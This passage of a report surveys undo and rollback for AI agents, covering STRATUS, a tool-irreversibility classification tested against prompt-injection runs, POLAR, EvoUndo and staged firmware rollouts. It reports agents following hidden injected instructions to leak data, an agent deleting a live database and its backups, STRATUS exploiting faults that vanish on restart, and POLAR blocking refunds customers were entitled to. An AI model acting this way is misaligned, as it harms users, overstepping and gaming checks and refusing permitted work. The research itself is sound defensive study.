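Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works, mostly about agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them (6%) offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took. The review searched specifically for work on rollback, so a neutral sample might contain even less. However, it mainly covers agents' stored memory and permissions, and it doesn't claim to include every relevant work.

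### Undo makes repairs more successful

The best evidence that undo helps an agent comes from repairing cloud services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that finds and fixes faults without human help. A repair goes like this:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system and how severe the problem is.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again and keeps the repair if the figure is no higher than before.
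4. If the figure is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands from newest to oldest. The repair agent can then try something else.

The severity is a weighted sum:

severity = *a* × active alerts + *b* × broken service commitments + *c* × unhealthy machines

The severity may rise during a repair. In one example, it rises from 12 to 18 while the agent takes a machine out of service, then falls to 9, so the repair stays. In another, a bad version of a program raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to its earlier state, with a severity of 15.

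STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones that it can. If the agent tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup volume.

Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo and retry. With one attempt at each, it solved 2. When it could retry but not undo, it solved 3, so retrying helped mainly when each attempt started from a clean state. The test was small, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large. The full system took about 14 minutes per problem and cost about 88 cents, compared with just over a minute and about 16 cents for a single attempt.

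On another benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but this result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, it took advantage of the artificial fault disappearing when it restarted the affected component, though real faults often come back after a restart.

The safety guarantee depends on the undo being exact, which Chen and colleagues admit is difficult in complex systems. It also depends on the monitoring detecting any damage. If a repair removed an archive that no running service used, the measured severity would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change.

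Developers also have a commercial reason to build undo, because it makes agents better at their work. In one of Planarian's tests, an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could return to an earlier point after dying.

### Classifying actions in advance

The four degrees of irreversibility among CIH's victims describe damage already done. Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore classify actions beforehand, so that software can decide when an agent must ask for permission. They sorted 536 tools from 20 collections into five classes. The tools let agents do things like edit files, manage code and handle payments.

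| Class | Can the action be undone? | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to undo | Go ahead | 62.1% |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
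| Irreversible | No, and nothing makes up for it | Never act alone | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 are in the irreversible class. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may be higher or lower, because agents use some tools far more than others. The classes are also drafts that the researchers prepared with AI help. Software treats an unfamiliar tool as irreversible unless its supplier has provided a trusted description of what it does.

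Sufi, a coauthor, then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Most of his ratings were AI suggestions that he approved. The ratings matched the original class for 75 tools, were higher for 67, and were lower for 6.

Sufi agreed with 58 of 68 ratings in the "no effect" and "irreversible" classes, but with only 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. He agreed on one of the 31 tools originally classed as restorable. That is a serious weakness, because the "restorable" class lets an agent change something without asking. Part of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

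The right class can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web form and closed the browser tab. Reopening the tab brought back plain text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

### Would the classes have stopped real attacks?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent was reading. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to particular actions. Their rules would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule requiring confirmation before every change would have paused 18.

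The new rules achieved the better result with few extra interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, they would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. That is still about 1.6 requests per run, so the classes don't solve the problem of approval fatigue. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions would have cut the requests to 1,087 but caught just 9 of the 29 attacks.

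The rules catch 11 more attacks than the simpler rule only because they treat fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data once an agent has read some. If they treated fetching as ordinary reading, they would catch 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule. The test therefore provides evidence about data leaks but little about wiped disks. It also can't show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause, since the runs had already finished.

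Saving copies of files before adding to them made surprisingly little difference. Of 59 recorded additions, 15 met the researchers' conditions for a private backup. Treating those 15 as restorable removed only one approval request from the harmless runs.

### Refusing actions with no way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which lets an agent make a change only if software has found a way to reverse it or make up for it.

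A person first lists which tools can undo which actions. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of undo steps that fits the current data. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1, compensation scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible effect makes the sequence's score 0. POLAR refuses any change that scores below 0.8.

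The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. With POLAR, average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. Five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges. A customer may be entitled to return a product even if the agent can't reverse the refund.

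Another test raises doubts about the airline improvement. The researchers removed so many of the undo rules that POLAR could find no way to reverse any change and refused almost everything. The model's score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with the full set of rules. The weaker models may have done better only because POLAR stopped them from doing as much.

A rule this strict would also block firmware updates on every PC without a reliable way back, including updates that fix security holes.

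### Is a saved BIOS image enough?

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. These conditions also apply well to firmware, which they don't discuss.

Suppose an agent on an office PC saves a complete image of the BIOS to the disk. It then installs a genuine update meant for a slightly different motherboard, and the PC no longer starts. The old firmware is safe and no outsider has acted on the change, but the agent can't write the image back because it and the program it would use both need a working PC. Keeping the image on another computer makes it easier for a technician to find, but someone still has to do the repair. The update belongs in the "hard to recover" class.

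| Arrangement | Is the old firmware saved? | Can the PC go back without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Image on the PC's own disk | Yes | Only if the PC still starts |
| Image on another computer | Yes | Only if the PC still starts |
| Second copy in protected flash memory | Yes | Yes, if the PC detects the fault |
| Second copy, with a test after each update | Yes | Yes, for faults that the test covers |

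A second copy of the firmware, like those in newer PCs, helps most because the PC can use it to restore itself. But the PC has to detect the fault first, and it may miss one caused by an unsuitable update that has a valid signature and lets the PC start. If that update disables the network connection, an agent working from another computer can't reach the PC to fix it.

A manufacturer can deal with this by having the PC keep the old version and restore it unless a program confirms within, say, ten minutes of the update that the disk and network work. This test should not rely on the agent's own assessment.

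The block on returning to older firmware can also prevent an agent from undoing a change. The agent may have a good image and a working PC but no authority to install the image.

The five classes also don't cover cases where a tool fails to do what the agent asked. For example, an update classed as restorable could still leave a PC unbootable if the power goes out halfway through.

### Updating a few PCs first

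In a staged rollout, an organisation updates a small group of machines, checks them, and then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike had no such process for the file that caused its 2024 outage.

In the earlier example, sending a bad update to 5,000 PCs at once costs $3 million. Starting with ten limits the loss to $6,000.

Rarer faults need a larger first group. If an update ruins a random 1% of PCs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a group of *n* is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

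- With 10 PCs, the chance is about 10%.
- With 100 PCs, it is about 63%.
- With 300 PCs, it is about 95%.

The first group of PCs to receive a change is in effect a test copy for the rest. A virtual machine can't fully replace that group because it doesn't have the real flash chip or the same components around it. If a fault affects only one motherboard model, including that model in the group matters more than the number of PCs.

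A ruined motherboard is just as hard to repair after a staged rollout, but the organisation still has plenty of working PCs, which a technician can use to download the right firmware and reprogram a chip. Many of CIH's victims had only one computer, so they had no spare to use this way.

### Testing the way back

Backups can fail when people need them, as the Swedish production company discovered. The organisation should test its recovery process on a spare PC of the same model, starting from the state that a failed update would leave. Installing the old version from a working desktop would show very little about whether the organisation could recover a PC that can't get that far.

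One successful recovery test is useful, but it doesn't show that recovery is reliable. After 30 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be almost 10%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. Most organisations won't run 300 tests on each PC model, so they should keep a few spare motherboards even if the PCs have recovery copies.

### Restoring can erase later work

Restoring an earlier state can also erase good changes people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, with the version-control program Git, and with SQLite, a small database system.

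In the file tests, an agent edited a document and a person then changed it. Restoring the saved version erased the person's work in all eight tests. A merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Git stores each set of changes as a commit. Undoing the agent's latest commit normally worked. But if a colleague had since added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. If the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

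In SQLite, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the colleague's row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so the recovery would have passed a test that compared only the starting and final states.

A simple check prevented some of these losses. For example, before reversing a change to a database row, the software can check that the row still contains the value the agent wrote, and otherwise leave it alone. The researchers used only two or four small examples of each situation, so the tests show how recovery can fail but not how often. They conclude that having an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy".

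*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger test, in which software had to undo one change to an agent's own setup and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot lost the later change in all 300 tasks. Saving and restoring only the values that the first change affected worked in all 300 when the later change was to a different part of the setup, and in 159 when both changes affected the same part. This method also succeeded where EvoUndo's own AI-written recovery programs failed, in 57 tasks with changes to different parts and 28 with changes to the same part. Those programs never succeeded in a task where it failed.

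Restoring a backup loses fewer changes with firmware than with a shared disk, since people rarely edit firmware between updates. An owner who restores yesterday's firmware might lose a few settings, rather than the full day's work a company could lose by restoring yesterday's disk.

### Backups the agent can delete

A backup offers little protection if the agent has permission to delete it. At PocketOS, one request removed both the live database and its volume-level backups.

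*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a recovery component called Chronicle, which saves a copy of the affected file or record before a destructive action. Chronicle runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify, so even a hijacked agent can't switch it off. If the copies are on the same disk as the originals, however, a disk failure or a command that erases the whole disk could still destroy them.

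Ordinary backups are safest when the agent can create copies but not change or delete them. A different account can remove old copies after a fixed period. This uses more storage, but not necessarily a lot. If an agent changes 20 gigabytes of data a day, keeping every change for 30 days takes about 600 gigabytes.

Firmware needs a similar rule. An agent that can update the main firmware may also be able to update the recovery copy. If it installs the same faulty version in both places, the PC has no working version to restore. The recovery copy should stay on the old version until the new one has worked for a while.

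### Effects that leave the machine

Restoring a backup doesn't undo an email that someone has read. Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model or a better plan doesn't help once an agent has done something irreversible. They propose changing the tools instead, for example by adding ways to cancel an action or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

Software can also hold an outgoing action before releasing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that checking held actions reduced irreversible mistakes. The delay works well for an email that can wait ten minutes, but less well for an urgent warning. Fokou recommends human approval for external actions that nobody can reverse.

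Changes to physical equipment can have the same problem, as with the food that shops had to withdraw after the refrigeration attacks.

Restoring an agent can even cause a new outside effect. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, crashes, and restarts from a snapshot taken before the payment. The bill looks unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit what the agent retries after a restore.
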